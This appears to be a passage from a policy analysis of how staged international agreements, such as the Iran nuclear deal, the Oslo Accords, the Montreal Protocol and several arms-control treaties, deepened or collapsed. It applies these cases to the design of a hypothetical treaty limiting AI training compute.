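Iran took its largest steps early. In the three months before Implementation Day, it removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor at Arak with concrete. The UN Security Council (2015) asked the IAEA to report as soon as it had verified this work, and the old UN sanctions ended when the report arrived. The steps that would have made the agreement hard to undo, ratification by Iran and repeal of sanctions by the United States, were eight years away. Until then, US sanctions relief depended largely on waivers that a president could refuse to renew.

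Sunset clauses would then remove the limits on Iran one by one. The cap on centrifuges was to last ten years. For fifteen years, Iran was not to enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power stations, or hold more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Some monitoring would last for twenty or twenty-five years. A Joint Commission of all the parties met to settle disputes, and the IAEA carried out the inspections.

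Normally, a permanent member of the Security Council can veto new sanctions. Under the snapback in the Iran resolution, a veto could instead restore old ones. Any party to the deal could report that Iran had seriously broken it, and the sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within thirty days to keep them lifted. The United States, Britain or France could restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, and Russia and China could not block their return.

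### The United States leaves and Iran follows in stages

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA on 8 May 2018, less than sixteen months after taking office. The Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance* notes that he did so despite Iran's verified compliance. Iran had twice slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, a reactor material, in 2016, but IAEA reports had repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping the main limits. Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. His administration also threatened to punish foreign companies that traded with Iran, so European governments could not preserve most of the deal's economic benefits.

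Iran kept to its limits for another year. From May 2019 it abandoned them in steps about sixty days apart, giving the Europeans time to restore its trade. It first exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment. In January 2020 it said it no longer accepted any operational limits. In 2021 it restricted the inspectors and began enriching to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent used in weapons. Talks with the Biden administration failed to bring either country back to the agreement.

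Transition Day still arrived in October 2023, but the only measures that took effect were those that required no one to act, such as the expiry of the UN restrictions on Iran's missiles. The European governments kept their own sanctions, Iran did not ratify the agreement on wider inspections, and the United States had stopped taking part.

### The snapback of September 2025

Britain, France and Germany could have triggered the snapback at any time after Iran broke the limits, but they waited for years, partly to keep talks possible. Their power to trigger it would end on Termination Day, 18 October 2025. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran stopped cooperating with the IAEA.

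The three governments gave notice on 28 August. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection duties and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. They accused Iran of not engaging seriously (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). Iran's foreign minister said that he and France had made progress but that France could not get American approval. On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). The sanctions returned on 28 September, twenty days before the power to restore them would have lapsed.

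The procedure worked as its designers intended, but it did not bring back the limits. Russia denied there were grounds for using it, and Iran said it would treat all restrictions as ending on 18 October. The United States had already restored its own, more damaging sanctions in 2018, so the UN measures gave Iran little new reason to concede.

The IAEA has also been unable to verify Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which it put at 441 kilograms before the June 2025 strikes. Another war began on 28 February 2026. In June the United States and Iran reached an interim deal that gave them sixty days to negotiate a broader one, but they immediately disagreed about the order of the steps. The agency's head said inspectors would visit the enrichment plants under the interim deal, while Iran said the visits would have to wait for the final one (Mint, *IAEA chief says Iran's nuclear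 sites will be inspected*). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still pressing Iran to admit inspectors to the bombed sites (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

### Why the Iran agreement failed

The European governments blamed the snapback on Iran's "clear and deliberate" violations, while Russia and China blamed the American withdrawal. The order of events supports the Russian and Chinese explanation for the first three years, since Iran was keeping the main limits when Trump withdrew and for a year afterwards. But the withdrawal does not excuse everything Iran did later. Iran had little civilian use for uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and it never gave inspectors a satisfactory explanation for traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Those traces came mostly from work before the agreement, but they gave other governments reason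 to doubt that Iran had ever given up the idea of a bomb.

Domestic opposition is the best-supported explanation for the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement. Majorities in both houses of Congress opposed the agreement in 2015, but they were too small to block it. Barack Obama did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty, so his successor could withdraw without congressional approval. He did so in 2018, although Iran's conduct had not changed since 2016.

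The sunset clauses, which critics of the design usually point to, did not directly cause the collapse, because none of the main nuclear limits had expired in 2018. But the prospect of expiry gave opponents one of their best arguments. A less noticed flaw is that the snapback protected only one side. The other parties could restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated, but if the United States restored its own sanctions, Iran could only stop complying, which would make it look like the offender. Iran had also given up most of its enriched uranium by then, which weakened its bargaining position and made leaving seem less risky to Washington.

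While the limits held, from January 2016 to the middle of 2019, Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, instead of two to three months. By 2024, American officials put the time at one or two weeks. Iran had also gained experience with faster centrifuges, which no later agreement could take away. The deal limited Iran's programme for about three and a half years and gave inspectors more detailed knowledge of it than they had ever had. Whether the deal was worthwhile depends on what would have happened without it, which might have been a war ten years earlier or another interim deal.

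### Five years to settle the Israeli-Palestinian conflict

Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) were both under pressure by 1993. A Palestinian uprising that began in December 1987 had made the occupation of the West Bank and Gaza a heavier burden on Israel. The PLO had lost its Soviet backers, and the Gulf states had stopped funding it after it sided with Iraq in 1990. Yitzhak Rabin won Israel's 1992 election after promising a quick agreement on Palestinian self-rule. Secret talks in Norway produced the first of the Oslo Accords, which the two sides signed on 13 September 1993.

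The Oslo Accords set an interim period of no more than five years. Israel would first withdraw from most of Gaza and from the West Bank town of Jericho, where a new Palestinian Authority would run civil affairs and a police force. Talks on a permanent settlement, covering borders, Jerusalem, refugees, Israeli settlements and security, had to begin by the third year. The accords had no provision for what would happen if those talks failed.

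A second agreement in 1995 divided the West Bank into zones with different degrees of Palestinian control. Israel was to hand over more land in three rounds by 1997, but the agreement did not specify how much in each, and Israel claimed the right to decide. Joint committees managed daily business. No outside body checked compliance, and disputes went to arbitration only if both sides agreed.

| Date | Event |
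|---|---|
| May 1994 | Israel leaves most of Gaza and Jericho, and the five years begin |
| November 1995 | An Israeli opponent of the accords murders Rabin |
| February–March 1996 | Palestinian suicide bombers kill almost sixty people in nine days |
| May 1996 | Talks on the permanent settlement formally open and then stall, and Benjamin Netanyahu, who had opposed the accords, narrowly wins the election |
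| January 1997 | Netanyahu agrees to leave most of the city of Hebron |
| October 1998 | Under American pressure, he agrees to hand over more land but carries out only part of the plan |
| May 1999 | The five years end without a settlement |
| July 2000 | The two leaders negotiate the main questions at Camp David and fail |
| September 2000 | A second uprising begins, which kills thousands |

The early steps removed much of the pressure to take the later ones. Palestinian police took over the cities, so Israel no longer had to patrol them, and it still controlled most of the land. Israel made peace with Jordan in 1994 and improved its relations with many other countries. The PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, now had a government to run, and foreign donors paid for it. Neither leadership was comfortable, but both found the interim arrangements easier to accept than the concessions a final settlement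 would require.

### Was Oslo's delay a mistake?

Both sides had grounds to suspect bad faith. The number of Israeli settlers in the West Bank, not counting East Jerusalem, grew from about 110,000 in 1993 to more than 190,000 in 2000. The 1995 agreement barred either side from changing the status of the territories before a final agreement, but Israel maintained that this did not cover building in settlements. Arafat suppressed Hamas, the Islamist group behind many of the bombings, only some of the time. This conduct shows that each side was improving its position for the final talks, but not that either had intended from the start to avoid them.

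Opponents on each side did a lot of damage. The political scientists Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter argue in *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002) that extremists attack during a peace process to convince the other side that its partner cannot be trusted. The bombings of early 1996 came a few months before the architects of Oslo lost an Israeli election by less than one percentage point. Such a small margin suggests that the attacks changed the result, although nobody can prove it.

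The five-year delay gave these opponents time to act and something specific to prevent. Yet Rabin and Arafat could probably not have agreed on Jerusalem or refugees in 1993, so insisting on a complete settlement might have produced no agreement. Ron Pundak, one of the Israelis who negotiated in Norway, argued in *From Oslo to Taba* (2001) that a settlement had been possible and that both sides' leaders had mismanaged the process. The failure at Camp David suggests that the disagreements were also large, but it doesn't show how large they would have been without seven years of new settlements and bombings.

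The Palestinian Authority was created for a five-year interim period and still existed more than thirty years later. Unlike KEDO, it employed tens of thousands of people and provided services that someone else would otherwise have had to provide, so even Israeli governments that distrusted it had reasons not to let it collapse. Palestinians gained limited self-government in the main towns, but they were also left with an interim arrangement that had no end date. Oslo is therefore a weaker example than the North Korean freeze of a failed agreement that was still worth having.

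The Gaza ceasefire of January 2025 repeated the pattern within weeks. It took effect on 19 January, the day before Trump's second inauguration, after he had publicly demanded a deal by then. In the first stage, which lasted 42 days, Hamas released 33 hostages, eight of them dead, and Israel freed nearly 2,000 Palestinian prisoners and withdrew from populated areas. The second stage was to free the remaining living hostages, end the war and remove Israeli troops, and the third was to return bodies and begin rebuilding. Talks on the second stage were due to start on day 16 but never seriously began. Both sides had reasons to avoid that stage, since one of Netanyahu's coalition partners had threatened to leave the government if the war did not resume, and Hamas would not accept losing power in Gaza. Israel wanted to extend the first stage instead, and Hamas refused. On 18 March Israel resumed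 large-scale bombing and killed more than 400 people in a day, according to Gaza's health ministry. The collapse did not undo the first stage's hostage and prisoner releases.

### Which steps failed?

Four breakdowns cannot show how often staged agreements fail, but they do show where these ones stopped.

| Late step | Type | Why it failed or took effect |
|---|---|---|
| US and North Korean ambassadors | Negotiated | Neither side agreed that there had been enough progress |
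| Full inspection of North Korea's past | Conditional | The reactors were never far enough along |
| Repeal of US sanctions and Iranian ratification, 2023 | Automatic date, but each needed a legislature | The United States had left, and Iran had stopped complying |
| End of UN missile restrictions on Iran, 2023 | Automatic | Took effect because nobody had to act |
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran, 2025 | Automatic after notice from one party | Took effect because the Council could not agree to stop it |
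| Palestinian permanent settlement | Negotiated | The deadline passed with no default outcome |
| Second stage of the Gaza ceasefire | Negotiated | The talks never seriously began |

Every negotiated step in the table failed, and someone benefited from each delay. Setting a date for the talks made little difference because there were no consequences when the date passed.

Conditional steps did better when the country taking them could meet the condition itself. Iran could remove its centrifuges without anyone's help, the IAEA could count them, and the reward came at once, so Implementation Day arrived three months after Adoption Day. North Korea's inspections depended on reactors that its adversaries had to build with money from their own parliaments. Those adversaries could keep the condition from being met, and so could North Korea, by obstructing the work.

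A fixed date did not help when someone still had to find the money or pass a law. KEDO's oil deliveries, for example, had a schedule but arrived late. The UN measures of 2023 and 2025 did take effect, even though the original supporters of the Iran nuclear deal could no longer control what happened. But the 2023 measure ended a restriction and the 2025 measure restored a penalty. Neither achieved the deal's aim of having Iran limit its enrichment and let inspectors confirm it.

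When the United States withdrew in 2018, it reversed a step it had already taken rather than missing one that was due. The agreed inspectors had found that Iran met the condition for that step. Even a perfectly written timetable for 2023 would not have prevented the reversal.

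## Can an agreement be written so that it tightens over time?

Most of the late steps in the Oslo Accords and in the North Korean and Iranian deals failed because somebody still had to agree to them, pay for them or pass a law after the pressure had gone. Some treaties depend less on new consent, either because a majority can tighten the limits for everyone or because the limits continue until a government acts to end them. A sceptic would object that governments agree to such rules only when they already expect to want tighter limits, and that they would have reached the same result without the rules. The ozone treaties are a good test of this objection because their limits tightened so far and so fast.

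### From a treaty without limits to a ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States soon banned them in spray cans, where cheap alternatives such as pumps existed, but American industry blocked a 1980 proposal to freeze other uses. Manufacturers then stopped most of their research on substitutes, according to *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021). The companies expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation.

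The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to research and information exchange, but not to cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which set limits that they soon tightened.

| Meeting | Limits on the main CFCs in richer countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from 1989, 20 per cent cut from 1993, 50 per cent cut from 1998 |
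| London, 1990 | Complete ban from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75 per cent cut from 1994, complete ban from 1996 |

In its original form, the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* applied the 50 per cent cut automatically unless a two-thirds majority, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. The parties never tested this rule because they adopted stricter limits first.

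The parties to the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) tightened it through a procedure called adjustment. Expert panels review the science, technology and costs at least every four years. The parties can then consider new cuts for any substance the protocol already covers. They must first try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after they are notified. A government that objects can avoid the new cuts only by leaving the protocol.

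Originally, the majority also had to represent at least half of all consumption, which protected the biggest users. The 1990 amendment, available from the UN Environment Programme, instead requires a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest, so either group can block a change. The parties have made every adjustment by consensus, but the voting rule may still have helped, since a government that expected to lose a vote had little reason to hold out. Nobody can tell how often that happened.

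Adding a new substance to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties adopted an amendment and also used the protocol's adjustment clause. The adjustment took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment took effect seventeen months later. Since the same governments agreed to both at the same meeting, the delay probably came from the procedure and not from their interests. But the clause mainly affected how soon states were bound, because every party had ratified all four amendments of the 1990s by 2014.

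### Why outsiders joined

Countries that stayed outside the protocol lost trade. Members stopped importing CFCs from them in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993, and the ban also covered products containing CFCs. An outsider could avoid these bans by proving that it kept to the limits. A member that rejects the controls on a substance counts as an outsider for trade in that substance, so refusing an amendment also restricts its trade. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more trade.

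Poorer countries wanted more than access to trade. The 1987 text gave those that used few CFCs an extra ten years to comply, but China and India considered this inadequate and stayed out. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay poorer countries' agreed extra costs of switching. The two groups have balanced representation on its executive committee. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

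Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), one group of substitutes, do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, the parties agreed to cut them as well. Most richer countries must reduce their use to 15 per cent of a baseline by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to reach 20 per cent, and a smaller group, including India and several Gulf states, has until 2047 to reach 15 per cent. The parties thus extended the treaty to a different danger more than forty years after the first warning about CFCs. Business interests helped here too. American chemical companies had developed replacements for HFCs and lobbied for the amendment, which the US Senate approved by 69 votes to 27 in 2022.

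### Would countries have given up CFCs anyway?

The economist Scott Barrett showed in 1994 that, in standard models, countries sign environmental agreements only when cooperation is easy. If this was true of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty required little more than its members would have done alone. Sandler and Murdoch found support for this in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* and suggested that the treaty might be mainly symbolic. National income and two measures of national preferences explained most of the variation in countries' CFC cuts in the late 1980s.

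Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, objected that much of Murdoch and Sandler's emissions data were estimates, which overstated the cuts compared with what countries reported to UNEP. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers at the time had to use the same estimates. Even if Murdoch and Sandler are right, their finding concerns the first cuts and does not show that the same countries would have gone on to a complete ban.

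Critics of the protocol's reputation also claim that industry already had substitutes. To check this, Dugoua counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of fourteen candidate substitutes, and compared them with those on chemicals that had similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. Counts for the substitutes were low and flat until 1987. Afterwards, patents rose by about 400 per cent and articles by about 500 per cent relative to the other chemicals. A second statistical method gave smaller increases, of about 135 and 180 per cent.

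Patents climbed gradually after governments signed, but they should have jumped immediately if companies had been hiding finished inventions. Patents also rose about as much for substitutes with no use in consumer appliances, so pressure from shoppers is an unlikely cause.

The study can't fully separate the protocol's effect from the effects of other events. In March 1988 scientists attributed the Antarctic ozone loss to CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer, announced that month that it would stop making them. Dugoua's patent comparison runs until 1992, so it also includes any effect of the stricter London limits. Still, companies had abandoned this research when they expected no regulation, so binding limits were probably part of the reason they resumed it.

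Dugoua argues that a modest limit can lead to a strict one by making research into substitutes worthwhile. Suppose the first half of a ban costs a country 4 and brings benefits worth 5, while the second half would cost 12 and bring 8. The government accepts only the first half. To comply, its companies develop substitutes, which reduce the cost of the second half to 6. The government now wants the complete ban, and would still want it if alarm had faded and it valued the second half at 7 instead of 8.

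A limit on training compute would also encourage research, but into getting more from the permitted compute. Unlike CFC substitutes, which kept food cold without destroying ozone, more efficient training methods would bring back the dangers of advanced AI along with its benefits.

### Why the climate treaties stalled

Governments copied the ozone model for climate change. A 1992 convention set aims and created regular meetings, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol added binding limits. Industrialised countries were to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012.

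The Kyoto Protocol required talks on later targets to begin by 2005, but it set none to apply if those talks failed. No country's target could change without its written consent. Governments agreed on a second round of targets only in December 2012, weeks before it was due to begin. Japan and Russia took no new targets, and Canada left the protocol. The amendment containing the new targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

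Different clauses might have avoided some of these delays, but national interests also favoured a climate agreement much less than an ozone one. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, compares estimates of each protocol's costs and benefits for the United States. The Montreal Protocol would bring benefits of over $3.5 trillion, mainly by preventing skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. The Kyoto Protocol would bring benefits of only $12 billion at a cost of $325 billion. Later estimates of climate damage are generally higher, but these figures help explain why the United States led on Montreal and rejected Kyoto.

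A few chemical companies made most CFCs and could hope to sell the substitutes. Fossil fuels, by contrast, are used throughout the economy, and a coal company has little to gain from solar panels. A ban on trade in goods made with fossil fuels would have covered almost all trade. If the Kyoto Protocol had let a majority tighten each country's target, even fewer countries might have accepted a target.

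Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries write their own climate plans and must submit a new one every five years. Each plan is supposed to be more ambitious than the last, but countries have no legal duty to achieve its target. New plans were due in February 2025, and Finke notes that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by September.

### How the United States gave up control of Intelsat

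Intelsat, an international organisation, built the first worldwide commercial satellite network. When it began in 1964, the United States was far ahead of its partners in building and launching satellites. European governments wanted to take part without making American control permanent, so the founders signed interim agreements.

Comsat, a private American company, managed the system and began with 61 per cent of the votes. Its share would fall as more countries joined, but never below 50.6 per cent. For important decisions, Comsat also needed the support of members with a further 12.5 per cent. The interim agreements required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, followed by a conference. The new arrangements were meant to be in force a year after the report was due. If the conference failed, the interim terms would continue, which suited the United States.

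The negotiations took more than two years, and the definitive agreements entered into force in February 1973, three years late. They created an assembly in which each state had one vote. On the board, votes depended on how much each member used the system, and no member could cast more than 40 per cent. International staff gradually took over management from Comsat. By the early 1980s, the American share had fallen to about a quarter.

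This negotiated step succeeded even though failure would have left the stronger side in control. The United States needed its partners, because an international call requires a ground station at each end and a network is worth more when it reaches more countries. Europeans were also beginning to develop alternatives. France and West Germany built their own satellite, Symphonie, but the United States would launch it only if they did not use it commercially, which gave Europe another reason to develop its own rocket. The deadline gave the weaker members an occasion to demand change, but their growing value as customers and possible rivals probably helped them more. A leading AI country would have less reason to share control, since its partners' access to the same models could erode its lead.

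### The naval treaty that Japan left

The Washington Naval Treaty set strict limits at the start that could be revised only by unanimous consent. The text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) allowed the United States and Britain each 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and other large warships), Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. In return for Japan accepting a lower limit, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases on many Pacific islands.

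The treaty took effect in August 1923 and was to remain in force until 31 December 1936. It would continue after that unless a party had given two years' notice, and one party's notice would end it for all five. The parties also had to hold a conference after eight years to consider new technology.

The naval limits did tighten once. The treaty restricted the size and guns of cruisers but not their number, so navies competed by building more of them. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed in London to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines too. The Japanese prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, secured ratification over fierce opposition from naval officers. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the following year.

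Japan then demanded naval equality with the United States and Britain. The State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934) announced on 29 December 1934 that Japan had given notice to end the treaty. Time reported that the whole world had long expected this. The United States argued that countries with different defensive needs could be equally secure without having equal navies. The treaty ended two years later. The United States, Britain and France signed a successor, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* of 1936, but it dropped the caps on total tonnage, and Japan did not join.

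A better exit clause would not have kept Japan in the treaty, because its army had seized Manchuria in 1931 and opponents of naval limits had taken control of its navy. The government was determined to leave, but it still waited for the treaty to end before it began building the battleship Yamato in November 1937. The ship was far above the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons. The notice period may have delayed construction, although design work had begun only in 1934 and would have taken time anyway.

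### Extension, notification and expiry in nuclear treaties

The negotiators of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it an initial term of 25 years because Italy, West Germany and others did not want to commit permanently. A conference would then decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. By May 1995 more than a hundred countries had sponsored an indefinite extension, so the conference adopted it without a vote. A majority was easy to secure because most states without nuclear weapons wanted to keep their neighbours from getting them.

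In 1995, the states without nuclear weapons could have refused to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanently until the nuclear powers made concessions. They settled for promises of a ban on nuclear tests, talks to end the production of material for bombs, and efforts to rid the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. The extension was permanent as soon as the conference agreed to it, but the concessions still had to be negotiated. Governments signed the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the other two promises have not produced treaties.

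After the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt two conventions, one on notifying other countries of accidents and one on providing help. The drafters could build on guidelines the IAEA had already published on both subjects. Neither convention required a country to make its reactors safer. A Convention on Nuclear Safety followed only in 1994, after the Soviet collapse had increased Western worries about old Soviet-designed plants. Its members submit regular reports for the others to review, but face no penalties for poor performance. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment requiring safety upgrades at existing reactors. The United States and several other countries objected, partly because of the cost, and in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

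New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It took effect in 2011 for ten years and could be extended by no more than five. The parties extended it in 2021, but Russia suspended its participation two years later. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments reached no formal agreement before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. If the limits had continued until one government gave notice, that government would have had to end them openly. One of them might well have done so, since mistrust over Ukraine was deep and many American officials wanted more freedom to respond to China's growing arsenal.

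### Do clauses do more than record interests?

The table shows what would have happened in each case if governments had failed to agree on the next step.

| Agreement | Result of failing to agree | Main interest at work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Scheduled cuts go ahead | Large health benefits and a market for substitutes | Deepened repeatedly |
| Kyoto Protocol | No new targets | High costs, with benefits spread across the world | Stalled after the first round |
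| Intelsat | Interim terms continue | The United States needed partners | Deepened, three years late |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Limits continue until a party gives notice | Japan wanted equality | Ended in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A majority chooses how long to extend it | States wanted neighbours without bombs | Became permanent without deepening |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Existing duties continue | Governments wanted to avoid costly upgrades | Survived without deepening |
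| New START | Limits expire | Mistrust, and concern about China | Ended in 2026 |

The comparison can't settle the sceptic's objection, because governments choose the clauses themselves. Governments that doubt they will want a limit for long are more likely to insist on an expiry date. When the limit later lapses, their initial doubts could explain it as well as the expiry date does.

Evidence from within a single agreement is more useful. The two procedures at London show that a clause can speed up a change that governments already want, and Europe's monetary union began on its default date after too few states had qualified for an earlier start. The Montreal Protocol probably went further and changed governments' interests by making substitutes profitable to develop and staying outside the agreement costly. Yet none of these clauses kept a great power in an agreement it had decided to leave,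 and the snapback clause used against Iran restored sanctions but not the limits on its nuclear program.

The Montreal Protocol's voting rule would be hard to copy in an AI agreement between the United States and China, because neither would let other countries outvote it on its own AI industry. The protocol's automatic cuts would be easier to copy. Arden and Belmont might agree at the start that their training ceiling will fall every year unless both vote to stop it. Under Finke's plan, by contrast, either could end the ceiling after five years by refusing to extend it. With automatic cuts, a government that had lost interest would have to get its rival's consent to stop them or openly leave the treaty.

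## What do large samples of treaties and peace accords show?

The ozone treaties and the North Korean freeze are famous because of how they turned out, so cases like these can't show how often agreements last. Political scientists have looked for patterns in samples of dozens or hundreds of agreements. Many of these studies count organisations, since it is easier to tell when an organisation has ceased to exist than when a promise is no longer being kept.

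### How often do international organisations die?

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traces 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. The three-member minimum excludes ABACC, the Argentine-Brazilian inspectorate, and would exclude any body that the United States and China ran alone.

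By 2015, 218 of the 561 organisations (39 per cent) had ceased to exist, after an average of 23 years. Many of these cases were reorganisations. Governments replaced 61 organisations with a successor and merged 40 into others. They dissolved 58 and stopped using 48. Only four ended when their founding treaty expired, partly because governments rarely set an end date for a whole organisation. About a fifth of the 561 ended without a merger or a formal successor.

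Only 47 organisations, or one in twelve, ceased to exist within their first ten years. Staged agreements usually schedule their later steps within about that time, so a joint institution will probably still exist when those steps fall due. It is less likely to survive if international conditions change. In the 1980s, 5 per cent of existing organisations ceased to exist, compared with 18 per cent in the 1990s, after the Cold War. *What Kills International Organizations?*, a later article by the same author, identifies outside shocks as a leading cause.

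An organisation's purpose also affects how long it lasts. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used hazard analysis, which estimates how much a trait raises or lowers a surviving organisation's risk of dying at any moment. If mergers and successions don't count as deaths, her figures imply that security organisations died at nearly four times the rate of technical and scientific ones. An AI inspectorate would probably count as a security organisation, even if it employed engineers, because she classes disarmament bodies that way. The long-lived technical bodies include the Universal Postal Union and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, whose work has little effect on the balance of power. An agency that set common standards for testing AI models would resemble them more than one that enforced a ceiling on training would.

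Large organisations were also less likely to die, although Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns that success may attract members as well as result from having them. Still, in *The Death of Major International Organizations* (2022), Dijkstra and Debre identified 21 major organisations that had died since 1815.

### Organisations that survive but do little

Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 that aimed at free trade among their members. For each year, she checked whether an organisation was active and whether its members traded as much as a standard model predicted. The model bases its prediction on the size of two countries' economies, the distance between them, and whether they share a border, a language or colonial ties. Gray called an organisation a zombie if it was active but its members traded less than predicted.

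Gray classed about 52 per cent of the organisations as alive, 38 per cent as zombies, which kept going without making progress, and 10 per cent as dead. Trade is a crude test, though, because an organisation's mission can change. The Economic Community of West African States did little to free trade but became known for its peacekeeping. Gray ran further checks to allow for such changes, and in a 2026 policy brief she listed "change" as a separate state, alongside life, stagnation, and decline or death. The AI summits might count as changed, since they have continued while paying less attention to safety.

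Gray thinks that good staff with some independence keep an organisation alive. She could not measure the quality of staff directly, so as a proxy she used the hardship pay that the US State Department offers for working in the organisation's headquarters city. Organisations whose officials had real powers were more likely to be alive, and organisations in cities with more hardship pay were more likely to be zombies. Location affected recruitment at the Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM, which put its secretariat in Guyana for political reasons when the country was relatively prosperous. As conditions there worsened, it struggled to fill senior posts.

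Governments might give independence only to organisations they already want to succeed, so independence could be a sign of commitment more than a cause of success. Gray partly guards against this by measuring officials' powers in practice and accounting for how similarly members voted at the United Nations. Her results fit the history of the Geneva AI talks, which had no specialist staff and were never held again.

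### What happens when a member leaves?

*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) examined 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014 and found 136 deaths, not counting mergers and successions. Withdrawals in general did not measurably raise the risk of death in the following year, and only 7 per cent of deaths came after any withdrawal. The departing state later rejoined in 40 per cent of cases.

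The withdrawal of a founding member was more dangerous, raising an organisation's estimated risk of death about fivefold. But only about 0.7 per cent of organisations die each year, so this estimate probably rests on only a few deaths after 74 such withdrawals.

The same problem weakens von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's most surprising result, that organisations were less likely to die after an economically powerful member left. They suggest that such an exit can prompt reforms or unite the remaining members. But their estimate is so extreme that probably no organisation in the sample died in the year after one. With about 100 such exits, the normal death rate would produce less than one death on average, so the absence of deaths shows very little.

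These findings also don't apply to a treaty with two members. If Arden or Belmont leaves, the agreement ends, however well the technical office works. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas dropped two organisations so small that one member's withdrawal could also end the organisation. Their main sample also ends before Britain left the European Union and before Donald Trump ordered a review, in February 2025, of every intergovernmental organisation to which the United States belonged. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025) cites that order as part of a recent run of exits.

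### Notice periods and end dates

Finke compared his own proposal with Koremenos and Nau's survey of notice periods. The survey shows what negotiators usually accept, but it can't show whether a longer notice period makes an agreement last.

Evidence on relaxation conditions is even scarcer. Finke examined eight cases from arms control and environmental diplomacy, and none of the treaties specified circumstances that would end the whole agreement. Anyone drafting such a condition for an AI agreement would have almost no previous results to learn from.

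End dates are more common, and some evidence suggests that they reflect governments' doubts. Koremenos's *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) studied a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that governments were more likely to limit an agreement's duration when they were uncertain about its future effects.

### The selection problem

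Governments' expectations also make it hard to compare strong agreements with weak ones. The best-known version of this argument is in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom. Other scholars had noted that states usually keep their treaties, even with little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement mattered little. The paper argues that states often keep treaties because the treaties ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. It adds that deeper commitments give states more reason to cheat and so need more enforcement.

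This can mislead researchers. Suppose 100 pairs of countries sign agreements, and half the pairs are friendly and half are hostile. Among the friendly pairs, 80 per cent of agreements last, compared with only 20 per cent among the hostile pairs. Inspections have no effect on whether agreements last in either group, but friendly countries accept them more often because they have less to hide.

| Pairs of countries | Agreements with inspections | Of these, lasted | Agreements without inspections | Of these, lasted |
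|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| Hostile | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| All | 50 | 34 (68 per cent) | 50 | 16 (32 per cent) |

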